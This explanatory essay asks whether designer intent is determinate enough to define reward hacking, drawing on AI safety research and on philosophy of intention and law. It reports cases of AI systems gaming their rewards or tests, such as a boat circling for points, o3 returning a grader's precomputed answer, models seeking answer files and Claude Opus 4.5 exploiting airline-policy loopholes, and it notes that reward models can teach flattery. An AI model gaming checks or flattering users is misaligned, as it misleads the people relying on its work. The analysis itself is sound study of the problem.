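# Indeterminate designer intent and what stands behind a reward function

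## Reward functions, designer intent and the claimed contrast with human values

A reward function is a rule that scores what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does in training, and training adjusts the system to raise its score. Designers choose the rule so that high scores will go with the behaviour they want. Sometimes the scores rise while the behaviour turns into something the designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The term implies that the system has failed to meet a standard. That standard is designer intent, or what the people who set the task meant the system to do, as distinct from what they wrote, expected or would later approve.

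People also pursue things that look like mistakes, but no one designed human values, so there seems to be no intention to check them against. The depth of this contrast between AI error and human error depends largely on how determinate designers' intentions are.

### How training on a reward works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, usually under the name of "agent", learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number, and repeats. Its policy is whatever determines which action it takes in which situation. At the start the policy is more or less random. The training algorithm then adjusts it over a great many attempts, so that actions which tended to come before high totals become more likely. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and an attempt lasts $T$ steps, the quantity that training pushes up is the average, over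 many attempts, of

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

Many versions of reinforcement learning give later rewards less weight. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

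The large language models behind current chatbots and coding agents first learn from large amounts of internet text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach them particular skills, such as mathematics and programming. When a program can check the result, developers can reward success directly. This method accounts for many recent gains in AI reasoning, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, but it can also teach a model to look for a hidden answer key.

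The training procedure doesn't use the designers' intent, so if the implemented reward differs from that intent, training follows the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states in a caption that the policy optimises the reward that someone actually implemented, "not the intent imagined by the designer".

### Why the written reward is a proxy

Even careful designers often cannot simply reward the outcome they want, because it happens too rarely for the agent to learn from it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent practically never achieves one, so an agent rewarded only for winning would receive no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters,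 collects gold or goes deeper. Dharna and colleagues recount that at a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there over and over instead of making progress towards winning.

In other cases nobody knows how to write the goal down, as with an appropriately polite tone, or nobody can measure it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the measurement problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a clean office, but the robot can judge this only through its cameras, so they reward it for seeing no mess. It can then earn the full reward by disabling its own vision. The designers might instead notice that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach. Bleach use and cleanliness normally rise together, but a robot trained hard to use more bleach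 may pour it down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Designers can also have people judge the behaviour instead of writing the rule themselves. In a 2017 experiment, which Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the clip that came closer to grasping an object. A model trained on these judgements supplied the reward. The people saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only seemed to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. Learned rewards still go wrong in language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an OpenAI reward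 model that scored text higher if it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it learned to mention them, OpenAI used those models' outputs to tune further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

In all these cases, a proxy reward drives training. This is the reward function the designers actually wrote or learned, seen as a stand-in for what they want. The true reward is the function that would capture exactly what they want, if such a function exists. Writers on the subject tend to assume that it does and to identify it with what somebody has in mind. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) does this explicitly. A user has an intent, $I$, which includes requirements the user never stated and alternatives the user has already rejected. The user types a prompt, $P$, which captures only part of $I$. The paper equates $P$ with the proxy reward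 and $I$ with the true reward, and treats everything in $I$ that is missing from $P$ as room for reward hacking.

### The standard definitions

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. One cause is reward hacking, which occurs when the objective the designer wrote down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They add that formal rewards are attempts to capture an informal intent. They also note that if an agent finds a bug in the program that computes its reward, the bug is, as far as the agent's training goes, part of how the environment works. Exploiting the bug is as valid a way to earn reward as any other, and it counts as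 a hack only when someone compares it with what the designer wanted.

The other standard definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, which defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Specification gaming and reward hacking now mean much the same thing. The post's main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent learned to turn the red block upside down instead, because this was easier than stacking it and also put the bottom face high off the table.

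Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict depends on what one is looking for. Someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward should count the flipped block as a success, even an ingenious one, but for someone who wants a stack of Lego it is a failure. The arm's movements and the reward it earned are the same in both cases, so the verdicts differ only because the intended outcomes differ.

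Later definitions still refer to intent, though not always the same person's. Dharna and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a training reward, which is judged by the developer's intent, from cheating on a task set by a user, which is judged by the user's. In November 2025 guidance on models that cheat in evaluations, the US standards institute NIST treats a test's validity as depending on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether it broke an explicit rule or should have known better. The formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does not mention intent, but even it requires a true reward against which to compare the proxy.

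### The boat race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress along it. OpenAI's researchers did not write this scoring rule, which came with the game. They assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

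The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Suppose that each of the three targets in the lagoon is worth $p$ points and that one turn around the lagoon takes $s$ seconds. Circling for $T$ seconds then earns about $3pT/s$ points, and this total grows for as long as the game runs. A boat that heads for the finish can collect only a fixed total, $F$, on the way. Once $3pT/s$ exceeds $F$, circling is the better policy by the only measure that training used. Dharna and colleagues point out that with a slightly different layout of targets, or without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle.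 The same scoring rule might then have produced a respectable racer, and nobody would have had reason to call the rule faulty.

The published accounts do not fully agree on what the boat should have done. OpenAI says that most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other players. Krakovna and colleagues give the intended goal as finishing as quickly as possible, and Dharna and colleagues give it as finishing ahead of the others. A slow boat racing even slower ones would meet Dharna and colleagues' description but not Krakovna and colleagues'. All three descriptions rule out staying in the lagoon.

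The boat agent had no means of knowing any of this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, observes that the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, let alone of how people meant the game to be played. Language models can have this knowledge. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the grading program had already computed. METR then asked ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Reward hacking has become rarer in some newer models but has not disappeared. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and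 at double-figure rates for several other companies' models.

### Human safety problems

Most of this research takes people's goals as given and studies how the machine may fail to serve them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, has questioned that starting point. Dai argues that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, or "human safety problems", so designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe and worry only about the machine.

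The central parallel is what machine learning researchers call distributional shift, in which a system that has learned under one set of conditions may behave badly under another. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to clean offices and then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Human judgement also developed under a narrow range of conditions. People learned what to want and whom to trust in a world without, for example, machines that can produce a persuasive argument for anything on request. Sudden power, new kinds of temptation or very strange choices might put people in situations where their values no longer lead to sensible judgements. AI could bring about all of these quickly, even if it did exactly as its users asked.

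It is still unclear how serious the problem is, and Dai has asked for empirical work on it. The parallel is also rather loose in its details. A table in *Human safety problem*, an entry on a personal wiki, pairs distributional shift with the mismatch between modern life and the environment in which humans evolved, and reward hacking with drug addiction, but its compiler calls it "probably a dumb idea". Dai sees an opportunity as well as a danger, since AI might support safeguards people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection.

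### The asymmetry claim and the reply to it

One objection to this parallel is the asymmetry claim, which holds that an AI system can be mistaken relative to an outside standard, its designers' intent, while human values have no such standard. When the boat circles in the lagoon, we can say what it got wrong because the people behind the scoring rule wanted it to race. Both the reward function and the agent can fail to match that intention. Evolution shaped human values but intended nothing. Parents and teachers did intend things, but an adult who departs from their wishes has not thereby made a mistake. If someone's values give odd answers in a strange new situation, we may dislike the answers, but then we are only judging them by our own values. On this view, human values are the standard, so it makes no sense to say that they have malfunctioned.

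The reply is that designer intent is much less settled than the objection supposes, and that it depends on something further. METR, which has examined many suspicious runs by hand, found that what counts as reward hacking can be "surprisingly ambiguous". In one of its programming tasks, models often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR had to decide whether this was cheating (it chose to count it). According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), task descriptions in ordinary language never list everything that they permit or forbid, which leaves a grey area. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts in 2016, and concede that they have no objective way to tell undesirable surprises from welcome ones. Designers may also disagree with each other or change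 their minds. Even where their intent seems definite, one can ask what makes it true that they meant this and not something slightly different, and why their intent should settle what the system ought to do. If the answers lead back to human judgements and values, then the standard for the machine rests on human values, which the objection says have no standard behind them.

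## What "unintended" means when nobody foresaw the case

Most definitions of reward hacking compare what a system did with what somebody intended, but leave "intended" undefined. People who say "I didn't intend that" may mean that they didn't foresee it, that it wasn't part of their plan, or that it went against their plan. In everyday life the listener can usually tell which they mean. When an AI system finds a strategy that no designer considered, it is often unclear which meaning applies, and the answer depends on what an intention is and how much it can settle in advance.

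### Intention, desire and expectation

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes intentions from forecasts by how people justify them. "I'm going to miss the train" and "I'm going to take the train" have the same grammar, but a speaker would support the forecast with evidence, such as the time on the station clock, and the intention with a reason, such as the price of petrol. On Anscombe's account, an intentional action is one to which the question "Why?" applies when it asks for a reason of this sort. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer that they did not know they were doing it.

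People may know what they are doing under one description and not under another. In Anscombe's example, a man sawing a plank knows that he is sawing it, but he may not know that the plank is oak, that it belongs to Smith or that his saw is squeaking. He is doing one thing, but he does it intentionally under some descriptions and not under others. In another example, a man pumps poisoned water into the cistern of a house to kill the leaders of a murderous regime who live there, and the pump happens to click out a rhythm. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* explains that he could give a reason if asked why he was poisoning the household, but if asked why he was tapping out that rhythm, he would say that he hadn't realised he was.

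The descriptions under which the man acts intentionally form a series. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills it to poison the household. Anscombe treats the last item as the intention behind all the earlier ones. Designers' actions form the same kind of series. They write a scoring rule to make the agent score highly, and they want high scores so that it will race well or stack blocks. Anscombe adds that people cannot be doing one thing to bring about another if they accept that the other will not follow. This suggests that we can find out what designers were aiming at by asking what information would have made them drop the rule. If OpenAI's researchers had known beforehand that a high score in the boat-racing game would not produce racing, they would presumably have looked for a different score.

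Intention also differs from desire. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) observes that a person can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both. Intending both would be irrational, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that the person could carry out.

A person can aim at something without expecting to achieve it. Bratman describes someone playing a difficult video game who doubts that the shot will hit the target, tries anyway and hits it through skill. The player hit the target intentionally. Philosophers disagree about whether one can, strictly speaking, intend what one does not expect to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), many hold that intending something entails believing that one will do it, partly because "I intend to do it, but I might not"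 sounds odd. This disagreement matters little for designers. Researchers often start a training run with little confidence in it, and if the agent does learn to stack the blocks, they have still achieved their aim.

Anscombe illustrates the difference between aiming and expecting with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. *Intention*, Thompson's (1998) encyclopedia article on Anscombe, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket. Similarly, if an agent fails to stack blocks, designers who only predicted that it would should revise their prediction, while designers who intended it to should change the agent or the reward that trained it.

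Approving of a result afterwards is different from having intended it, because people can approve of things nobody aimed at. Someone who misses a train and meets an old friend on the platform may be delighted, but did not miss the train in order to meet the friend. Similarly, a designer may like a surprising result without having intended it.

### Unfinished plans

Most intentions are incomplete when people form them. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday without yet having decided how to get to the airport. The traveller settles this as Sunday approaches. Existing plans rule out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because the traveller also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. A taxi or a bus after the meeting would both do, and the traveller chooses between them by weighing speed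 and convenience against cost. Taking the taxi would be consistent with the plan, even though the traveller had not intended to take it all along.

When one party has the intention and another carries it out, the party filling the gaps may not be the one who made the plan. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, review interactive AI systems from 198 papers and, drawing partly on Bratman, sort the gaps in what users convey:

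- An *underconstrained* intent leaves a detail open because any reasonable choice would satisfy the user.
- An *underexpressed* intent includes a definite answer that the user has not conveyed.
- An *indeterminate* intent includes no answer yet, although the user does care. Shown some alternatives, the user would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing requirement while doing so.

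*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* proposes equating the user's prompt with the proxy reward and the user's intent with the true reward. This fits underexpressed intents well, since the user knows something, the prompt leaves it out, and the model exploits the omission. It fits indeterminate intents badly, because the missing requirement is not yet in the user's mind either. It is also hard to tell the two cases apart from the outside. Ram and colleagues note that a system may ask the same sort of follow-up question to draw out a preference the user already has or to help the user discover one. A clear answer to "Is this what you meant?" therefore doesn't show that the user meant it before being asked.

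### Three senses of "unintended"

Behaviour may be unintended in the sense of *unforeseen*, meaning that the designers did not expect it. What they expect changes as they learn more. They may be astonished the first time an agent exploits a bug in a simulator, but by the tenth time they may expect it.

Behaviour may also be *not aimed at*, even when everyone foresaw it, though people can still be responsible for it. The owners of a robot arm know that training wears out its motors, but they don't train it in order to wear them out. In one version of Anscombe's pumping case, the man knows that the water is poisoned but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry holds that he nonetheless poisons the household intentionally, as a foreseen consequence of what he does intend, but agrees that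 he did not intend the harm.

Finally, behaviour may be *contrary to the aim*, meaning that it fails to achieve what the designers wanted or achieves it in a way that breaks a condition they set on the means. For example, OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that a grading program had already computed. The answer was correct, but the user wanted fast code that would compute it.

A behaviour is a hack only if it is contrary to the designers' aim and also scores well. An agent that wanders at random defeats its designers' purpose, but it isn't hacking because it doesn't score well. A hack need not be unforeseen. If OpenAI's researchers had trained their boat a second time on the same score, they would have expected it to circle in the lagoon, and the circling would still have been a hack. Being unforeseen also isn't enough to make a behaviour a hack, or every original solution would be reward hacking.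 Taking "unintended" to mean "not aimed at" would also be too broad, because it would include every incidental habit an agent picked up while learning to do its job well.

### Whose intention counts

Calling behaviour unintended still requires saying whose aim it goes against. In what *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls misspecified-reward exploitation, the aim is the developer's. Nobody can diagnose this from the behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward function trained the model. In task gaming, where a model cheats on a task that a user has described, the aim is the user's, however the model was trained. In one of the essay's examples, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says that the evaluation will look at syllable structure and the number of nature words. The model's reply has the right number of syllables in each line, but the first line is the word "tree"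 five times.

Both often happen together, as when a flawed training reward teaches a model to cheat on programming tasks, but either can happen without the other. If a reward learned from people's judgements scores flattery too highly, a language model trained on it will learn to flatter. The developers did not want this, but a user who asked for an opinion on a poem and enjoyed the praise may have no complaint. A model can also learn to cheat on users' tasks even when its training labelled every outcome accurately and rewarded only correct ones. The user then has a complaint, and the developers may look for a fault in the reward function when it has none.

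In ordinary use, more people's aims may matter. A company that uses a model for customer service has its own aims, which may differ from the developer's and the customer's. The people who write a test also have aims. The same behaviour can serve some of these aims and defeat others, so calling it "unintended" is unclear unless we say whose aims it defeats.

### A surprising move in Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its Move 37 in the second game was highly unexpected. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, and players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, DeepMind's David Silver recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players have since accepted the idea as part of their knowledge of Go.

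Nobody at DeepMind had thought of that move, but they wanted the program to win, and the move was a legal way to do so. They could therefore approve of it without changing their aim. If they had set out to build a program that played in the traditional style, perhaps for teaching, the same move would have been a fault. Go is an unusually easy case because its rules completely define the legal moves and the winner.

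Silver also describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner patterns people had refined over thousands of years, then discarded some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study the program's patterns. An observer who judged the program by human practice would have concluded that it was getting worse.

Dharna and colleagues stress that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. We therefore can't tell them apart by how surprising they are or by how the system found them. Comparing the behaviour with the aim is enough to separate Move 37 from the flipped Lego block, but this helps less when people can't agree on what the aim was.

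### A surprising route through an airline's rules

One such case comes from Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a benchmark run by the company Sierra in which models act as customer service agents and follow a written company policy. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the grading rubric expects the model to refuse them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes how the model responded to a distressed customer who wanted to fly two days later. The model found that the policy let passengers on any ticket, including basic economy, change cabin, and let passengers in higher cabins change their flights. It therefore planned to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights, which would cost the customer more.

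The benchmark scored this as a failure. In its announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it failed because the benchmark's designers had not anticipated it. Anthropic added that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

Anthropic was more ambivalent in the system card, a longer technical document about the same model, which describes two loopholes. One was the upgrade, which could end with the model moving the passenger back down to the cheaper cabin. In the other, the model would sometimes cancel a booking and make a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Anthropic wrote that the model did these things even when they conflicted with "the apparent intent of those policies", and that the policy was designed to prevent the outcome the upgrade led to. It considered the behaviour helpful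 to customers, but also saw a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets so that people who want flexibility will pay for it. A customer who buys an upgrade and then changes flights has done what the airline hoped. Moving back down to the cheap cabin afterwards would defeat the purpose, at least if the airline refunded the difference. But if the airline wants those bookings to stay fixed whatever the customer pays, the upgrade alone defeats the purpose. The airline is imaginary, so there is only the written policy and whatever its authors had in mind, and it is hard to say whether they had settled which purpose they meant. The announcement praises only the version in which the customer pays more and doesn't mention the downgrade, which may explain some of the difference in tone between the two documents.

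The case is also an odd example of reward hacking, because the model lost points by using the loopholes. The written policy was loose, but the grading followed a stricter reading of it. When Anthropic corrected the airline section, the model's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, although the corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading. In a further test, Anthropic reworded the policy to state that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This doesn't prove that the original policy had that purpose, since the new wording may have added it.

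### Excluding what nobody thought of

The benchmark's designers might answer Anthropic that they never meant to allow upgrades as a way around the rule, whether or not they had thought of them. This would be an ordinary reply. In a note to section 70 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines being asked to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the person must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when giving the order.

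The expected answer is no. The person never thought about dice, and gambling with dice is certainly a game, but the protest still seems true. An intention can therefore exclude things that its owner never considered, so a designer's failure to rule out a surprising strategy is not an adequate defence of it. The people who rewarded the height of the red Lego block's bottom face could truthfully say they hadn't meant for the block to be flipped, even if they had never pictured it upside down. It is harder to explain what makes such a statement true, and Wittgenstein's own remarks on following a rule add to the difficulty.

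The dice case works well because it is extreme. Suppose the children had instead learned a card game with matchsticks as stakes. The person who gave the order might again say "I didn't mean that", but it is much less clear that the matter was already settled when they gave it. In the sections around the dice note, Wittgenstein argues that the word "game" has no sharp boundary and works well without one. He insists that we can't say where the boundary runs because nobody has drawn it, not because we are ignorant. This is indeterminacy in the strict sense, in which there is no fact to be ignorant of. Wittgenstein says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary, he could not recognise it as the one he had always wanted to draw, since he had not wanted to draw one.

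Wittgenstein compares this with making a sharp copy of a blurred picture. Several sharp rectangles could correspond to one blurred rectangle, and no single one is the right copy. Similarly, a vague intention has several admissible interpretations, which are ways of making it exact that fit everything already settled about it. Gambling with dice is outside what the person wanted under every admissible interpretation, while the matchstick game may be outside under some and inside under others. If the colours run into each other without any outline, a circle or a heart would be as good a copy as a rectangle. Wittgenstein thinks that people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this position. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to give tasteful or considerate answers.

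Intentions have gaps as well as blurred boundaries. "Stand roughly there" has a blurred boundary, because some spots are neither clearly near enough nor clearly too far away. Wittgenstein's example of a gap is a chair that vanishes as he goes to fetch it, comes back a few moments later so that he can touch it, and then seems to vanish again. We have no rule for whether to call such a thing a chair, and we don't need one, because chairs don't behave like that. But a training algorithm tries an enormous number of actions and reinforces whatever scores well, so it may lead an agent into a situation that nobody had needed a rule for before.

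### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers face the same difficulty when they have to apply a rule to something its makers never imagined. In a 1957 lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

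Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), traces the problem to two human handicaps. Rule-makers don't know everything the future will bring, and this leaves them with a "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who made the park rule were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting these in. They never decided whether some of that peace should give way to a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not occurred to them. Studying their intention more closely won't answer it. Someone has to weigh the two interests and choose, which makes the aim more definite than it was.

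If Hart is right, some verdicts on surprising strategies are decisions, even when designers present them as reports of what they meant all along. Imagine that an office-cleaning robot, rewarded for tidiness, starts gathering the loose papers on desks into neat piles. Its designers were thinking of dust and coffee cups, and had never weighed a tidy desk against the owner's ability to find things on it. They may have good reasons to tell the robot to stop, but they would be settling a question that their original intention left open.

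Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation*, a teaching note, raises a problem for this view. If judges make law when they decide borderline cases, a man they fine for running a rickshaw through the park is punished for something that was not clearly illegal when he did it. Fairness to the cleaning robot is probably not a pressing concern, but "reward hacking" would be the wrong name for what it did, because the term implies that it violated an intention, and the designers formed the relevant intention only after they saw the piles.

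In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to Hart's lecture, Lon Fuller (1958) denies that words settle even the easy cases. He argues that we can exclude a car without hesitation only because we already see roughly what the rule is for. Its purpose may be to keep the park quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, and nobody needs to find out which, because a noisy car has to stay out either way. But suppose some local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not at all obvious that the rule excludes it.

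Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest two people under it. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other is a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge would be unfaithful to the law if they fined the man with the pillow and freed the passenger, even though only the passenger slept. He plainly expects the answer to be no.

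A designer who followed Fuller would give more weight to the reward's purpose than to its wording. This approach can count against a system even if its behaviour achieved nothing. METR's decision to treat attempts to read a non-existent answer file as cheating is like fining Fuller's man with the pillow, who had not yet fallen asleep. The approach can also excuse a system that breaks the letter of an instruction but serves its purpose. Fuller's explanation of the easy cases suggests a rough test, which is to write down every plausible statement of what the designers wanted and check whether the strategy is acceptable under all of them, some or none. Circling in the lagoon was wrong under every published description of the boat race's goal, but whether the upgrade was acceptable depends on which plausible purpose the airline's rule is taken to have.

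Hart's toy car is a case this test can't settle. Everyone may agree that the park rule is meant to preserve peace, but that agreement doesn't determine how much peace to give up for a child's toy. A purpose, like a rule, has a penumbra of unclear cases. Fuller would probably have allowed a judge less freedom here than Hart did. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), judges in Hart's penumbra decide somewhat as legislators do, whereas Fuller thought that purpose should still guide them.

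Schauer also points out that Fuller's "purpose" is closer to the purpose a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving than to what the drafters had in mind. The difference matters for designers. When OpenAI explained the boat race, it appealed to both its researchers' assumptions and most people's understanding of the game. Appealing to what most people would understand makes a verdict less dependent on the memories and second thoughts of a few engineers. It also makes a judgement about what it is reasonable to want part of the standard, and that judgement comes from human values.

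Hart still thought that some rules can settle nearly every case in advance. The rule against killing is one, because hardly any circumstance would make us think differently about it. In other areas, such as what counts as a fair rate for a public service, legislatures set a broad standard and leave an agency to work out the details as it learns about the industry. Designers can divide their work similarly. They can forbid an agent to tamper with the program that computes its score, since they will almost never want an exception, and wait to decide how a robot should handle the papers on the desks until they have seen what it does with them.

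## When designers' intentions conflict or change

A large language model may have hundreds of designers. Some write a document describing how the model should behave, others build the reward, contractors rate sample answers, and managers decide what to release. These people may want different things, and any of them may change their mind after seeing what the model does. Lawyers in the United States have long argued about a similar problem, because many of them think judges should apply the Constitution as its framers intended.

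### One document with many authors

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in "The Forum of Principle" (1981) that a judge can't learn what the framers intended from historical research alone. The judge first has to decide whose intentions count, how to combine them into one, and whether to follow the framers' general principles or their opinions about particular cases. Dworkin thought judges had to justify these choices by political morality, since it would be circular to justify them by the framers' intentions.

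Even deciding whose intentions count is difficult. Delegates in Philadelphia drafted the U.S. Constitution in 1787, but state conventions approved it. Teuber (1988), in *Original Intent or How Does the Constitution Mean?*, recounts that James Madison, who took the fullest notes in Philadelphia, considered the draft "a dead letter" until the conventions gave it force. If anyone's intentions mattered, they were those of the people who approved the text. Teuber compares the drafters to writers at a greeting card company, whose thoughts matter much less than the sender's.

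Suppose an AI company's behaviour document requires concise answers, but the contractors who rate answers consistently prefer long ones. A model trained on their ratings will become long-winded. The document's author could fairly call this reward hacking, even though the model gives the contractors the kind of answers they prefer. The manager who approved both the document and the ratings may never have thought about length.

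Dworkin considers two ways of combining the intentions of many people. One is to look for intentions that a majority shared. But people who agree on a principle often disagree about how to apply it, so a majority may support a principle even though no particular reading of it has majority support. Majority views may even contradict each other. Suppose three designers of a coding agent all agree that two conditions must hold for the agent to be allowed to change a project's tests without asking. The tests must be part of what it should fix, and it must be allowed to change whatever it should fix without asking.

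| | Tests are part of what it should fix | It may change what it should fix without asking | It may change the tests without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer B | Yes | No | No |
| Designer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each designer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. If the agent corrects a faulty test, we can show by majority vote both that the designers allowed this and that they forbade it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can always avoid it.

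The other way is to construct a representative intention, which is close to what most members wanted but may not exactly match any one member's intention. Someone has to judge which differences between members matter. A reward model trained on pooled ratings is a similar composite. Unless its developers adjust the weights, a contractor who rates a thousand answers has ten times the influence of one who rates a hundred. Dworkin raised a similar question about whether framers who spoke more often in debate should count for more.

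Groups also reach agreement by leaving things out. Teuber retells Benjamin Franklin's story of a hatter whose friends each struck a few words from his shop sign until only his name and a picture of a hat remained. Vague wording can also produce agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that legislators will more readily vote for a text that each of them can read in the way they prefer. A vague sentence in a company's behaviour document may therefore hide a point on which its writers never agreed, and questioning them all afterwards would reveal the disagreement.

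### Principles and expectations

A single author can have conflicting intentions. In *Bork's Jurisprudence*, a 1990 review of a book by the judge Robert Bork, Dworkin imagines telling an estate agent to get the highest possible price for his house but to do nothing unfair. The agent thinks bluffing is unfair, but she knows he disagrees. He sincerely believes both that she should do nothing unfair and that bluffing is fair. She can't follow both convictions, because she thinks they conflict.

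Finding out which conviction the owner holds more strongly won't help her, because the owner sees no conflict between them and regards the permission to bluff as part of what fairness means. She could ask how the owner thinks agents should interpret such instructions, but the answer would be one more opinion to consider, and she would still have to decide whether it settled her duty. The same difficulty would arise for a language model that negotiates for a company under an instruction to be honest, if the people who wrote the instruction considered bluffing honest and the model's other training suggested that it wasn't.

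Dworkin's legal example is the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. He supposes that its framers wanted to end certain kinds of discrimination against black Americans, accepted segregated schools, had never considered racial quotas, and mostly saw nothing wrong with laws that favoured men. The clause might then forbid only the practices they expected it to forbid. It might instead require whatever equality for black Americans actually involves, which could rule out segregated schools. It might require equality between races, which could also affect quotas, or equality among all citizens, which could protect women. All four readings fit these suppositions about the framers' thoughts, but they differ over which of those thoughts determine the law.

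Whittington objects in *Dworkin's "Originalism"* that the breadth of the framers' principles is a question for historical evidence. People sometimes use general words for something fairly specific, so a general phrase doesn't prove a general intention. This objection may carry more weight for AI than for constitutional law, because designers are usually still alive and often leave drafts, messages and test cases. If designers writing a rule against discrimination in hiring had rejected a draft that mentioned accents, that would be good evidence for a narrow reading. But better records would not have helped the estate agent, who already knew exactly what the owner thought.

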